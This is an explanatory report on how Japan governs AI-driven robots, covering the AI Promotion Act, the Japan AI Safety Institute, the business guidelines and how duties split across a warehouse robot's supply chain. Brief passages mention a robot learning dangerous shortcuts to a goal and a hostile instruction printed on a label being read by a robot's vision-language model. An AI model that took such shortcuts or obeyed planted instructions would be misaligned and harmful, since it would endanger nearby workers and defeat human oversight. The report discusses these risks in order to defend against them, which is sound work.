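# Japan's policy on AI-driven robots and their safety

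## AI-driven robots and the Japanese bodies that set rules for them

Japan's government uses laws, guidelines, technical standards and funding conditions to try to bring AI-driven robots into everyday use safely. Japan has no statute specifically for these robots, but its binding rules on workplaces and public roads apply to robots with or without AI. Most of what officials have written about the AI itself is soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and plans that shape conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a public body that writes evaluation guides, described guidelines as the country's main instrument of AI safety in its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

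Japanese officials usually use the term "physical AI" for AI that takes in sensor data, makes decisions, and acts on the physical world through motors or other actuators. Researchers also call it embodied AI. An AI robot is a robot whose perception, planning, dialogue or control relies on learned models. In lecture slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office (2026) described a shift from having robots memorise actions to having them understand the world around them.

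### Two ways to pick goods in a warehouse

Suppose a robot arm has to move mixed goods, such as a shampoo bottle, a bag of rice crackers and a boxed toy, from a bin into a customer's carton. With a conventional robot, an engineer first takes the arm through each movement, and the controller stores the positions and replays them. This method, called teaching playback, was the norm for industrial robots until recently, according to the AI Robotics Strategy (*ＡＩロボティクス戦略*, 2026), a plan that an inter-ministry liaison conference adopted in March 2026 and amended in May. Taught robots are precise and reliable, but someone has to design the process, build fixtures that hold each item in a known place, and teach the arm again when the goods change. A crumpled bag in an unexpected corner of the bin may stop the work.

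A vision-language-action model (VLA) removes much of that preparation. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the shampoo in the left carton", and outputs the arm's next few movements. Ordinary controllers turn these into motor commands, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the bottle is in the carton. Developers train the model rather than write a program for that bottle. They use demonstrations (imitation learning), trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning) or both, with data from real machines and simulators.

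Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are a type of robot foundation model, a large model trained on varied robot and other data so that developers can adapt it to many tasks and machines. The ministries behind the strategy treat VLAs and similar models as the leading approach for now, but allow for later designs that predict more directly how physical scenes will change.

The same flexibility makes it hard to prove that the robot is safe. Machinery safety means finding a machine's hazards and reducing their risk through design, guarding and instructions, and it starts from a description of what the machine is for. An engineer can list every path, load and speed for the taught arm, then fence off the space it can reach. The engineer can't list every item, instruction and movement for the arm with a VLA, so has to test a sample and argue that the untested cases will resemble it.

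Functional safety offers a partial solution. It is the part of safety that depends on a control or protective system working correctly, such as a light curtain that has to halt the arm when a worker reaches in. The parts of a machine that carry out its safety functions form the safety-related system, which is separate from the rest. If the VLA stays outside that system, a bad grasp in a fenced cell breaks a bottle at worst. The separation helps less if the fence is removed or the robot carries boxes among people, because an emergency stop cannot detect that the arm has picked up a leaking bottle of bleach.

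Updates also complicate certification, because a certificate describes only the product that an assessor examined. The liaison conference wants data from working robots to be used to retrain the models, and it expects makers to move to robots whose functions are defined and updated by software. A retrained model might handle the average parcel better but one kind of bag worse, and the assessor's old test results would not reveal this. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know where it will be used. The firm that does know the site is often a system integrator, which combines robots, tools and software into a working installation for a customer, but it may know very little about how the model was made.

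The ministries list safety and reliability, long tasks, evaluation methods and the division of responsibility between the parties among the remaining obstacles. They also worry about the gap between simulation and reality, since a model that performs well in a simulated warehouse may fail in a real one, and they plan mock-up sites to narrow it. They hope Japan's experience will help secure the safety of the whole system that contains a model, as distinct from the model alone. It is sensible for a warehouse operator to look for evidence about the whole system, but this leaves open what the model's developer has to show to anyone.

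### Strong in factories, weak elsewhere

Japan is already a leading maker of conventional industrial robots. The liaison conference puts the country's share of the industrial robot market at about 70% in 2024. This figure comes from a survey by NEDO, the government's funding agency for energy and industrial technology, on the competitive position of Japanese companies' goods. The ministries describe the market as centred on cars and semiconductors, but do not specify whether the share is of units or of sales. The figure also differs from the production share that the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's world body, reports. Production share counts robots built, while NEDO's survey compared Japanese companies with foreign rivals.

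Japan has lost ground in service robots, which work in areas such as logistics, retail and security. The ministries say that the world market for these robots is already much larger than the one for industrial robots, and that Japanese makers reacted late to customers who wanted something affordable and easy to install. They say this happened because domestic demand outside manufacturing never grew large enough to support mass production, and because Japanese firms had not fully adapted to the industry's shift from hardware and software built together for one purpose to standard modules that buyers can combine. Earlier government plans, in 2015 and 2019, produced trials and some useful groundwork but not the wide adoption that officials had expected.

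The government keeps trying because Japan is short of workers. The population is shrinking and ageing, and the ministries describe the resulting shortage as structural. They say a lack of staff now limits whether businesses in many industries and regions can keep operating. They list manufacturing, logistics, construction, nursing care, security, waste disposal, disaster response and defence as fields where the work is physically heavy or dangerous and workers are scarce. This explains why the strategy emphasises multi-purpose robots, including humanoids, which are meant for many tasks and settings, and why it aims for about ten million AI robots in the country by 2040. Self-driving cars and drones share much of the technology, but the ministries left them to other policies.

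The government therefore also has reasons to want these robots in use quickly, and in places with far more untrained bystanders than a car factory.

There is disagreement over whether Japan's old strengths will carry over. The ministries argue that Japan is well placed because competition is moving from the scale of data and computing towards skill in integrating models, hardware, control and safety design on site. Makoto Shiono is less hopeful in *Japan's manufacturing sector and the race for physical AI*, a June 2026 commentary published by the Institute of Geoeconomics. He argues that most of the value lies in foundation models, and that the companies able to build them are in the United States and China. A robot maker without its own model would have to rely on another company's platform. He does expect Japanese makers to keep their advantage for the near term in standardised factory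 work, where fast, exact repetition still matters most.

The dispute matters for safety as well as trade. If Shiono is right, many AI robots in Japan will run on models from foreign developers. Rules for robot makers, or for employers who install the robots, will affect those developers only indirectly, through what their customers ask of them.

### Who can compel and who can advise

Ministries, public agencies and industry associations share responsibility for AI robots. The table covers only each body's role in this field.

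| Body | Part in AI robots | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Coordinates AI policy and administers the AI Act of 2025 | Under the Act the state can inquire, guide and advise, without penalties |
| Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) | Leads on robot industry policy; writes the AI Guidelines for Business with MIC; oversees IPA with the Digital Agency | Advises on AI; has separate powers under product safety law |
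| Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) | Writes the AI Guidelines for Business with METI | Advises on AI; has separate powers over radio equipment |
| Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) | Responsible for workplace safety law, including rules on industrial robots | Yes, chiefly over employers |
| National Police Agency | Responsible for the Road Traffic Act, which matters for delivery robots | Yes, through law that local police enforce |
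| J-AISI | Writes guides and develops evaluation methods | No, advises only |
| IPA | Houses J-AISI's secretariat | No, advises only |
| AIST, a national research institute | Studies the safety of robots that work beside people; helps to draft standards | No, advises only |
| NEDO | Pays for research and development, including work on a robot foundation model | No, but can attach conditions to its money |
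| Japan Robot Association (JARA) | Industry association; works with the government on safety and security | No, advises only |
| Robot Revolution and Industrial IoT Initiative (RRI) | Council of industry and other parties; works with the government on safety and security | No, advises only |
| AI Robot Association (AIRoA) | Develops a robot foundation model under a NEDO contract | No; it is a developer |

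MHLW and the police have the clearest power to compel compliance, MHLW in workplaces and the police on roads. Neither began regulating robots because of AI. The bodies that write specifically about learned models can mostly only make recommendations, and the table lists no authority that licenses robot foundation models.

A revision of the AI Act could change that somewhat. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require businesses with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures, backed by reports to the state, recommendations, and orders with penalties (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026). A week later, the group presented an outline that covers foreign providers too and reserves penalties for those who defy reporting duties or orders (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象*,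 2026). The outline concerns high-performance AI that somebody could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, not accidents such as a warehouse robot dropping a crate on a worker's foot. A robot foundation model would therefore probably come under such a law only if it could also be misused in those ways.

### The Japan AI Safety Institute

Of these bodies, J-AISI has the task closest to judging the AI inside a robot. The government founded it in February 2024 on the instruction of Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, a few months after the AI Safety Summit in Britain. It is a government-related organisation in which twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technical bodies take part. The twelve include MHLW and the National Police Agency, which have the power to compel compliance. J-AISI's secretariat is inside IPA, an agency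 under METI and the Digital Agency. IPA long used the English name Information-technology Promotion Agency and in 2026 announced a change to Innovation Platform Agency.

J-AISI's mandate is to support the government with research on AI safety, evaluation methods and standards, to act as a hub for companies and researchers in Japan, and to work with its counterparts abroad. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) includes physical risks, alongside psychological and economic ones, among those that AI safety is meant to reduce. J-AISI has had a sub-working group on robotics since the 2025 financial year, and in July 2026 it published a guide to evaluating AI robots. It has no power to regulate, so it cannot require companies to follow the guide.

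The Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), put the institute's staff at 31 in April 2026, including people who also hold posts elsewhere, compared with more than 200 at its British equivalent. The plan foresees 60 staff during the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has set a goal of 200, to match Britain. The supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year provided 8.8 billion yen for the expansion, compared with 380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. J-AISI's organisational slides from July, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), show that the secretariat had regrouped its six teams into three groups, for strategy, evaluation research and safety verification.

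The Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI had lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and had so far produced only guides for companies. J-AISI did release an open-source evaluation tool in September 2025, but the Cabinet Office noted that outside contractors such as NEC had developed a tool of this kind for it, one that checks for harmful output. J-AISI calls itself a virtual organisation. It says that its many partners have different rules for handling information, that its layers of governance make it slow to respond, and that AI specialists are hard to recruit on civil-service terms.

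The most concrete item for robots in the new budget is a commission for AIST to research the safety of machines that work alongside people, with guidelines and proposals for international standards to follow. The Cabinet Office also wants J-AISI to extend its testing from language models to AI agents and then to physical AI, and to contribute technical knowledge to a future third-party certification scheme. It has asked ministries to lend J-AISI about 13 officials, five of whom would work on data quality, certification, and safety guides for fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education.

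## How Japan governs robots and AI through voluntary rules

Most Japanese guidance on AI robots is voluntary, but a company that ignores it can still lose a customer or a lawsuit. Ministries have issued non-binding guidance for robots since 2007. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 gave AI guidelines a statutory basis but added no fines.

### How a guideline gains force

A ministry usually begins by convening a study group that includes the companies it hopes to influence. A study group on robot industry policy, for example, started work in September 2008 with robot makers, service providers, users and researchers as members. According to a Cabinet Office document, all of them shared an interest in safety standards and rules. In such groups, companies learn early what officials expect, and officials learn what companies consider feasible. Companies can also try to keep demanding requirements out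 of the text.

Once a guideline exists, officials can use administrative guidance, which consists of requests rather than orders, to press companies to follow it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, compliance is voluntary and officials may not treat a company unfavourably for refusing. Many companies comply anyway because they will need the same ministry's cooperation later or fear bad publicity. This can work on foreign companies too. After foreign video generators produced clips resembling well-known Japanese works, requests from the government and the governing party led to some improvements, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). A developer whose model reaches Japan only inside another company's robot may care less about its reputation there.

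Contracts can turn a recommendation into an obligation. A warehouse operator could require its system integrator to keep the test records that a guideline recommends, and sue if the integrator didn't. American companies sometimes cite a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute NIST in contracts and purchasing requirements, according to *日本の AI 法制*, a newsletter on Japan's AI law (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026). A public body that buys robots could also write a guideline's recommendations into its tenders.

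Guidelines can also matter after an accident. In a negligence case, a Japanese court asks what a reasonably careful person would have foreseen and done. A guideline doesn't bind the judge, but it can serve as evidence of what careful companies do. In a 1996 medical case, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume negligence when a doctor departs from the precautions in a drug's package insert without a good reason and an accident results. The insert in that case specified how often to measure blood pressure. A guideline that only calls for "adequate safety" would be much less useful to a court because it doesn't specify what precautions to take.

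### From robot guidelines to AI guidelines

Japan's robot guidelines go back to METI's Robot Policy Study Group (2006), whose report called for safety guidelines for "next-generation" robots, meaning those that would work outside factory cells. The group assumed that robots are useful. It wanted makers to reduce risk as far as possible in the design, then protect against the remaining risk, for example by preventing malfunctions. It also proposed a centre to collect and analyse accident reports.

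A draft followed within a year. UPI's *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007) reported that it covered robots that might soon clean and cook, and defined risk as a combination of how often a danger occurs and how serious it is. The drafters also wanted every advanced robot to log the injuries it caused. METI issued the final guidelines in 2007, and the writers of later Japanese robot safety guides have used them as a reference.

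The definition of risk only works if a maker can estimate how often each danger will occur. This is difficult for a cleaning robot in a busy home, and even harder if the robot runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

Officials also used special zones, where a local government could relax a particular national rule to test the effects. Fukuoka obtained a zone in 2003 for testing robots on public roads, and Tsukuba obtained one in 2011 for small vehicles that people ride on pavements. The New Robot Strategy of February 2015 made regulatory reform part of a five-year national plan. The planned reforms included easing rules that kept robots out and writing new ones where none existed. The industry council now called RRI grew out of that strategy.

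Japan developed its AI guidance separately from its robot guidelines. In March 2019 a council of ministers adopted principles for a human-centred AI society, based on dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. METI's Iino (2024), in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, presented these principles as the foundation of the AI Guidelines for Business. METI and MIC first published the business guidelines in April 2024, after several narrower guidelines. The robot guidelines dealt mainly with machines injuring people, while the AI principles also covered issues such as privacy, fairness and transparency. In version 1.2 of the business guidelines, the ministries brought the two subjects closer together by adding risks from physical AI.

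METI set out the theory behind this approach in reports on "agile governance" from the early 2020s. Its officials argued that detailed procedures go out of date quickly, so the state should set goals, let companies choose how to meet them, and revise the rules often. According to Iino, the business guidelines ask each company to analyse the conditions and risks, set goals, design a system, run it, evaluate the results, and start again when circumstances change. The company should also tell the people affected what it is doing.

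For the warehouse arm, the operator might set the goal that no heavy item ever falls within reach of a worker. The operator would then limit what the arm may lift near people, record every dropped item, and review the limit after each model update. This approach is attractive for fast-changing technology, but it depends on learning from mistakes, and a robot's first serious mistake may injure someone.

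### What the AI Promotion Act requires

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) passed on 28 May 2025 and came fully into force on 1 September. Most of its 28 articles concern national and local government. Japanese Law Translation, the government's database of translated statutes, has an English text.

Article 2 of the Act defines AI as both technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and systems that use that technology to process input and produce output. Robot foundation models easily fit this definition, although the Act mentions neither robots nor physical injury.

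Article 7 gives businesses two duties, neither of which is to make the AI safe. They must try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with government measures. The article applies to anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or uses AI in business, so in the warehouse it would cover the model's developer, the robot maker, the integrator and the operator.

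Article 13 requires the state to write guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, the state collects information on AI, analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and considers countermeasures. It then gives guidance, advice and information to businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures". One Asia Lawyers point out that the Japanese wording requires the state to take such steps, rather than merely allowing it to.

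If the warehouse arm injured a packer, officials could use Article 16 to study the accident and advise the companies involved. The Act does not let them enter the developer's offices, seize its test records, take the robot out of service or impose a fine. They would need another law for that, such as one on workplace or product safety.

In Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, Akira Komatsu writes that the government may disclose the name of a business that violates its obligations. One Asia Lawyers is more cautious, citing press reports that officials were considering this for some cases. The Act has no explicit provision on naming businesses, so the government would presumably rely on its general power to provide information. Committees in both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive demands for disclosure.

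The Act does not expressly cover companies abroad, but the responsible minister told the Diet in April 2025 that it applies to those that do business with people or companies in Japan. A foreign developer that licenses a model to a Japanese robot maker would therefore probably have the same duty to cooperate as a domestic one. Neither would face a penalty for declining.

The government must also review how the Act is working and change it if necessary. In a resolution, a lower-house committee asked the government to consider binding rules, graded by risk, if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

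### The guidelines and plans under the Act

The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, adopted the non-binding Guidelines for Appropriateness on 19 December 2025 to fulfil Article 13. By design, the guidelines contain no single definition or minimum level of "appropriateness" and leave each organisation to work out what is suitable for its own AI and role.

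As One Asia Lawyers summarise the text, businesses and research bodies should do five things:

- manage AI across its whole life cycle, with senior management involved;
- be open about training data, limits and prohibited uses;
- ensure adequate safety;
- plan for breakdowns so that they can limit the damage and recover quickly;
- take account of the people and companies whose data they use.

The safety item is less useful for robots than its name suggests. It focuses on the risk of people using AI for crime and on technology, such as watermarks, that helps people recognise AI output. A robot maker concerned about injuries such as crushed fingers would find more help under life-cycle management, which includes monitoring and evaluation, and under planning for breakdowns, but the guidelines don't specify how many failures are acceptable.

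The AI Basic Plan, required by Article 18, directs the government's own work. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Physical AI was already on the research agenda. Minoru Kiuchi (2025), then science minister, had listed it and AI robots in slides on that year's innovation strategy.

On 14 July 2026, the cabinet approved a successor, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which gives physical AI much more weight. In its summary, the Cabinet Office names physical AI and industry-specific AI as the two areas in which Japan should concentrate, and lists AI robotics and self-driving vehicles under physical AI. The government promises to promote foundation models that handle several kinds of data and to build evaluation facilities and test beds. It also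 wants to avoid dependence on particular vendors or countries, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). A choice of suppliers would help a robot maker that distrusted one model, but the maker would still have to determine which model was safe.

The government promises to use Article 16 more quickly and to keep reviewing its rules, including the AI Promotion Act. It also plans to keep examining who is responsible when AI causes harm, and expects to revise the plan every year for now. These ministry commitments place no new safety duties on robot makers, though they may make funding and test sites easier to get.

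### The dispute over voluntary rules

The official case for this system comes mainly from the AI Strategy Council and its AI institutional study group (2025), whose interim report (*中間とりまとめ*) led to the Act. The study group met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. Its members accepted that penalties make rules more effective, but argued that a law with penalties has to define exactly what it covers, which takes time and leaves little flexibility, while officials can change guidelines as the technology changes. They also argued that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that new regulation might discourage them from research and new services. They concluded that the state should regulate only where it cannot expect voluntary effort to be enough.

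The record gives some support to the argument about speed. METI and MIC published the business guidelines in April 2024, updated them that November and had reached version 1.2 by March 2026. But the Act took less than seven months from the interim report to full effect, so legislation in Japan isn't always slow. A law with penalties would probably have taken longer. To support the claim that companies would become too cautious, the study group offered only a general impression of Japanese business, without measurements.

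The argument from existing law is stronger for robots than for chatbots. The study group listed laws that apply when AI products malfunction, including those on workplace safety, vehicles, medical devices and product liability, and ordinary negligence law. A factory owner who installs a dangerous AI robot already has binding duties. The argument is weaker for the company that trained the robot's model, since most of those laws concern the finished product or the place where people use it.

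The main criticism is that nobody can enforce voluntary rules. The study group's own report cites a KPMG survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. The survey measured opinion about AI in general, so it doesn't show that the rules fail, but it weakens the idea that light rules are the best way to get hesitant people to use AI. The study group replied that a law can influence companies without penalties by stating their duties. But the duties in Article 7 are to use AI and to cooperate, so stating them doesn't do much for safety.

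Uptake is another problem. The study group cited a 2023 PwC survey in which fewer Japanese than American companies were taking steps to govern AI risk. The survey predates the business guidelines, so it cannot show whether they helped. In November 2025, the official opening a meeting of METI's expert group on the business guidelines (2025) acknowledged that the text had become too long. METI's answer was to make it easier to use, clarify ambiguous terms and add examples. This may help a small integrator that wants to comply and has no legal department, but it will not change the behaviour of a company that has decided not to comply.

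Critics can also object that companies have too much influence over rules they may later ignore. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the governing party's AI subcommittee heard from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, TikTok, Palantir and other companies, and from groups worried about copyright and the imitation of voices. For its session on physical AI, the Liberal Democratic Party lists only METI and a specialist from Nomura Research Institute, with no representative of workers or consumers. These hearings do not prove that companies got what they wanted, and some companies complain of having too little say. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, protested that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft second plan, after a similarly hurried consultation on the Guidelines for Appropriateness, and asked for about a month. Short deadlines probably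 hurt small companies and citizens' groups more than companies that officials already consult.

Pressure for stronger powers has also come from the governing Liberal Democratic Party. In its May 2026 white paper, the party still supports guidelines but says Japan has few effective ways to deal with AI problems that existing laws don't cover. It argues the government should stop waiting for a serious accident before drafting legislation. It asks the Cabinet Office to consider penalties and other measures against unscrupulous companies that defy requests under Article 16, partly because other governments have broader powers to obtain information in an emergency. It also wants continued study of whether developers and providers of AI that is important to society should report on their safety arrangements.

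The party's proposals for robots are more tentative. The party asks METI to convene experts on whether owners or makers should have to register AI robots or notify the government of them, and on safety standards, certification, insurance and responsibility for accidents. It also wants more test sites and special zones to speed up adoption. Unusually for a document on industrial policy, the white paper raises the safety of the underlying models on which physical AI depends, but it does not propose a mandatory test for those models. The draft revision of the AI Promotion Act from November 2026 takes up the idea of penalties but does not answer the party's questions about robots.

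## What the AI Guidelines for Business ask of robot makers and users

The AI Guidelines for Business are meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI in its work, including public bodies. MIC and METI published version 1.2, the first to cover physical AI, on 31 March 2026. The guidelines are voluntary, but they matter for robots because they set out tasks for every company involved, from the developer of an AI model to the business that uses a robot running on it.

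### The main text and the appendices

The main text of MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) covers why companies should manage the risks of AI and what they should aim for. It begins with definitions and principles for everyone, then has separate parts for AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. Nine appendices cover how to put the guidelines into practice, with explanations for each role, case studies from companies such as NEC and SoftBank, advice on contracts, and checklists.

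The ministries set out ten common principles. Each business should put seven into practice itself: a human-centric approach, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries expect businesses to work with the rest of society on the other three, which are education, fair competition and innovation.

Safety is the most important of these for a robot that could hurt someone. A business should avoid harm to people's lives, bodies, minds and property. It should make sure the AI is accurate enough for its task, keeps working in varied conditions, and stays under human control when necessary. It should also analyse the risks, warn others about dangers, and plan how to respond if something threatens safety. The effort required depends on how severe and how likely the harm could be. The main text sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum speed for a robot arm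 near a person.

The remaining tasks depend on a company's role:

- **An AI developer** builds AI systems, which includes collecting data and training models. Version 1.2 makes clear that this also covers post-training, meaning later adjustments to a model that somebody has already trained.
- **An AI provider** builds an AI system into a product, service or business process and supplies it to others. It may also run the service for them.
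- **An AI business user** uses the AI in its own business, in the way the provider intended, and tells the provider when conditions change.

One company can hold several roles. The guidelines aren't addressed to people who use AI privately or are only affected by it, although businesses are supposed to protect both groups. They also leave out companies that only supply data, such as one that films people packing boxes and sells the recordings to a model developer. The developer is responsible for that data.

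### How physical AI entered version 1.2

Version 1.1, from March 2025, did not define physical AI or list its benefits or risks. When the ministries asked their expert committees for comments that October, several members wanted physical AI added. One suggested that the government consider mandatory transparency about safety trials and explainability.

On 2 December, the secretariat of MIC's AI governance study group (2025) presented a proposal, *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点*. Its examples of physical AI were Tesla's driving system, a patrol robot from the security company Secom, a floor-cleaning robot, and a Yaskawa Electric arm that plans its own work. It listed eight risks and illustrated most of them with an incident.

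| Risk | Incident |
|---|---|
| Collecting personal data without permission | A prototype household cleaning robot recorded images inside homes, and the images leaked |
| Sensor errors | An industrial robot mistook a man for a package, and he died |
| Skewed training data | A soap dispenser reacted differently to different skin colours |
| Physical accidents | The same death |
| Unethical use | A police force dropped a policy on lethal robots after public protest |
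| Learning dangerous ways to reach a goal | None |
| Decline over long use | An ageing sensor misled an automatic train control system, and many people died or were injured in the collision |
| Opaque decisions | A car hit a trailer during automated driving, someone died, and investigators struggled to establish the cause |

The secretariat noted that some of these incidents involved older technology. The soap dispenser and train failures probably did not depend on a learned model. The list is therefore better evidence that automated machines can injure people than that AI robots bring new dangers. It gives no incident for the risk most specific to learned models, which is that a machine will discover a dangerous shortcut.

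The secretariat also proposed countermeasures for each role. Developers would build in an emergency stop, train on varied data, and test abnormal situations in simulation. Providers would check safety regularly and explain what to do after a failure. Users would judge where the robot is suitable and follow safety procedures. The secretariat assigned simulation only to developers, although an integrator with a digital copy of the actual warehouse could probably run more realistic tests.

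The definition of physical AI changed several times. The December version described software and hardware, such as sensors and actuators, that together perceive, judge and act in the physical world. By 12 March, when the ministries presented their list of changes, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), the draft specified that physical AI acts through actuators and directly affects the real world, such as by moving or handling things.

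At that day's meeting, the study group's chair, Susumu Hirano, traced the draft back to METI's old Robot Policy Study Group, which had defined a robot by its sensors, its intelligence and control, and its drive system. MIC's minutes, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第 32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第 30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), also record his view that AI now improves a robot's sensing as well as its thinking, and that this brings new risks as well as convenience.

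The final definition differs from the earlier ones. In the ministries' provisional English translation, physical AI is a system that takes in information about its environment through sensors and processes it with an AI model. The system "autonomously infers and determines strategies for achieving objectives given by humans" and then "acts on those strategies without human intervention".

The definition no longer mentions actuators or the real world. Read literally, it might cover a camera system that detects smoke and sends an alarm, but not a robot arm that waits for a worker to approve each pick. Excluding the arm would be awkward, because human approval is one of the safeguards the ministries recommend. It would make little practical difference, though, since the guidelines' broader term "AI system" explicitly includes robots and the general principles apply to the arm either way.

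In February, a committee member, Nakagawa, asked for the text to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Officials agreed to consider a note, and a footnote to the definition of AI agents now says that autonomy includes partial autonomy. The definition of physical AI has no such note.

The definition also describes a whole system, so a robot foundation model is not physical AI on its own. It can't sense or move anything until someone installs it in a machine. The model's developer still counts as an AI developer.

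### Safeguards against unintended actions and physical harm

The practical advice on physical AI is mostly in the appendices. According to the March list of changes, the ministries added three main benefits: making up for worker shortages, improving safety, and supporting care and daily life. They also added autonomous mobile robots to their examples of AI systems.

The ministries listed unintended actions among the risks, though they discussed these mainly for AI agents. They also warned that physical AI has many inputs and outside connections for an attacker to exploit, and that its complex internal structure may make it harder to control. Some of the attacks they considered use ordinary language. With a VLA, the robot's camera might even read a hostile instruction from a printed label.

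The main text contains the most direct advice on physical harm. Developers should set requirements for how the AI performs in expected and unexpected conditions, and for how to minimise risks such as losing control of a connected robot. Providers should take measures against the same risk, such as guardrails, which are technical limits on what the AI can do. Both passages seem to predate the revision, since the March list places the additions on physical AI in the definitions and the appendices. The emergency stop proposed in December appears in neither the list nor the main text.

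The main new safeguard in the AI Guidelines for Business is human judgement. Providers of AI agents and physical AI should build in a way for a person to make or approve decisions, and users should rely on that person's judgement when an output could cause serious harm. A worker can't approve every small movement of a fast arm, so a warehouse would have to choose when the arm should stop and wait for approval. It might require approval when the arm handles an unfamiliar item or moves a heavy load near a person.

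People who approve an AI's decisions all day also tend to trust it too much. The ministries call this automation bias, and recommend training people and having them think for themselves about the reasons for a decision before they approve it. This is hard when the reasons are unreliable, and the ministries warn in their advice on AI agents that the reasons a language model gives are merely plausible text and do not explain how it reached its decision. Osamu Sudo, who chaired the March meeting, called the place of human judgement an important question for the next revision.

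The other safeguards are more routine. Developers should check that nobody has tampered with a model before they build on it, and limit the data that the AI handles. Providers should give the AI only the permissions it needs and restrict the tools and systems it can connect to. They should also delete data left on hardware, such as a camera's recordings of workers. Users should regularly check records of what the AI has done and report on them. These checks would help a warehouse find out why an arm dropped a crate, but only some of them could prevent such an accident.

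### Four companies and one robot arm

For the warehouse in the first section, suppose one company trains a VLA and a robot maker builds it into an arm. A system integrator installs the arm, and the warehouse operator runs it. The table shows how the ministries' three roles apply to these companies.

| Company | Role | Main tasks | When it gains another role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI developer | Use suitable data; state the conditions for safe use; reduce the risk of losing control of a connected robot; explain updates; keep development records | AI provider, if it also runs the model as a service |
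| Robot maker | AI provider | Keep to the developer's conditions; make sure that the arm performs well in expected use; document the system; share information about failures | AI developer, if it adjusts the model for its own arm |
| System integrator | AI provider | Compare the warehouse with the conditions the developer expected; add safeguards; give the operator instructions | AI developer, if it retrains the model with data from the site; AI business user, if it writes its software with a code-generating AI |
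| Warehouse operator | AI business user | Follow the instructions; check that the arm works as specified; review records of its actions; report changes at the site | AI developer, if it retrains the model for new goods |

The main text doesn't name system integrators, but they fit the provider role because it includes verifying AI systems and connecting them to other systems. The warehouse therefore has two providers with the same official tasks, and each could assume that the other had tested the arm with the actual goods. The ministries say companies should use their contracts to settle who is responsible.

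Suppose the warehouse starts to stock honey in glass jars. The operator should tell the integrator, which should then check whether the jars fall within the conditions for which the developer considers the model safe. The integrator can check this if the developer has specified rigid items of up to two kilograms, but has to guess if the developer has said only that the model is suitable for "general picking". The ministries ask developers to state the expected scope of use but do not specify how precise they should be.

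Updates cause a similar problem. The developer should explain what it has changed and why, and the providers should manage changes to the system properly. But the main text does not specifically tell anyone to repeat the tests at the warehouse before the new version goes live.

The ministries ask more of developers of the most advanced AI systems, which could include large robot foundation models. They encourage these developers to consult the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The code lists an AI system's capacity to control physical systems among the risks to test for. By March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese, had reported on how they follow the code.

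Some work, such as real-time monitoring, doesn't clearly belong to any role. At the February meeting, a member named Hayashi said the guidelines treat monitoring as periodic work, such as internal and external audits. He argued that AI that changes its own behaviour during use needs technical monitoring in real time, with a way to cut the AI off. He was speaking of AI agents, but a robot arm that learns from each pick would raise the same problem. In the warehouse, the integrator, the operator or a remote service company could do this monitoring, but the main text doesn't assign it to any of them.

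According to MIC's minutes, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 29 回） 議事概要* (2026), Fujimoto, an MIC official, acknowledged that keeping the existing roles could make the provider's responsibilities too broad. The ministry might separate out the work of running an AI system within the three roles, or add an "AI operator" role. Hirano was wary of a fundamental change, because the AI Promotion Act also assumes the three roles and companies already work with them, but he agreed that the boundaries between them were becoming unclear. Version 1.2 keeps the three roles.

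Sakuma, a member from the AI Governance Association, an industry group, welcomed the decision to count post-training as development, since companies had often been unsure which role they held. But he noted that developers now range from those that build foundation models to those that only adjust them, and they do not all have the same information. If the robot maker adjusts the VLA with a few hundred demonstrations, it becomes an AI developer without knowing much about the original training data. The guidelines tell it to choose a suitable model and to check the licence, the training data and whether the model is authentic, but its ability to check the training data depends on how much the original developer discloses. Sakuma thought later versions should distinguish between levels of developer.

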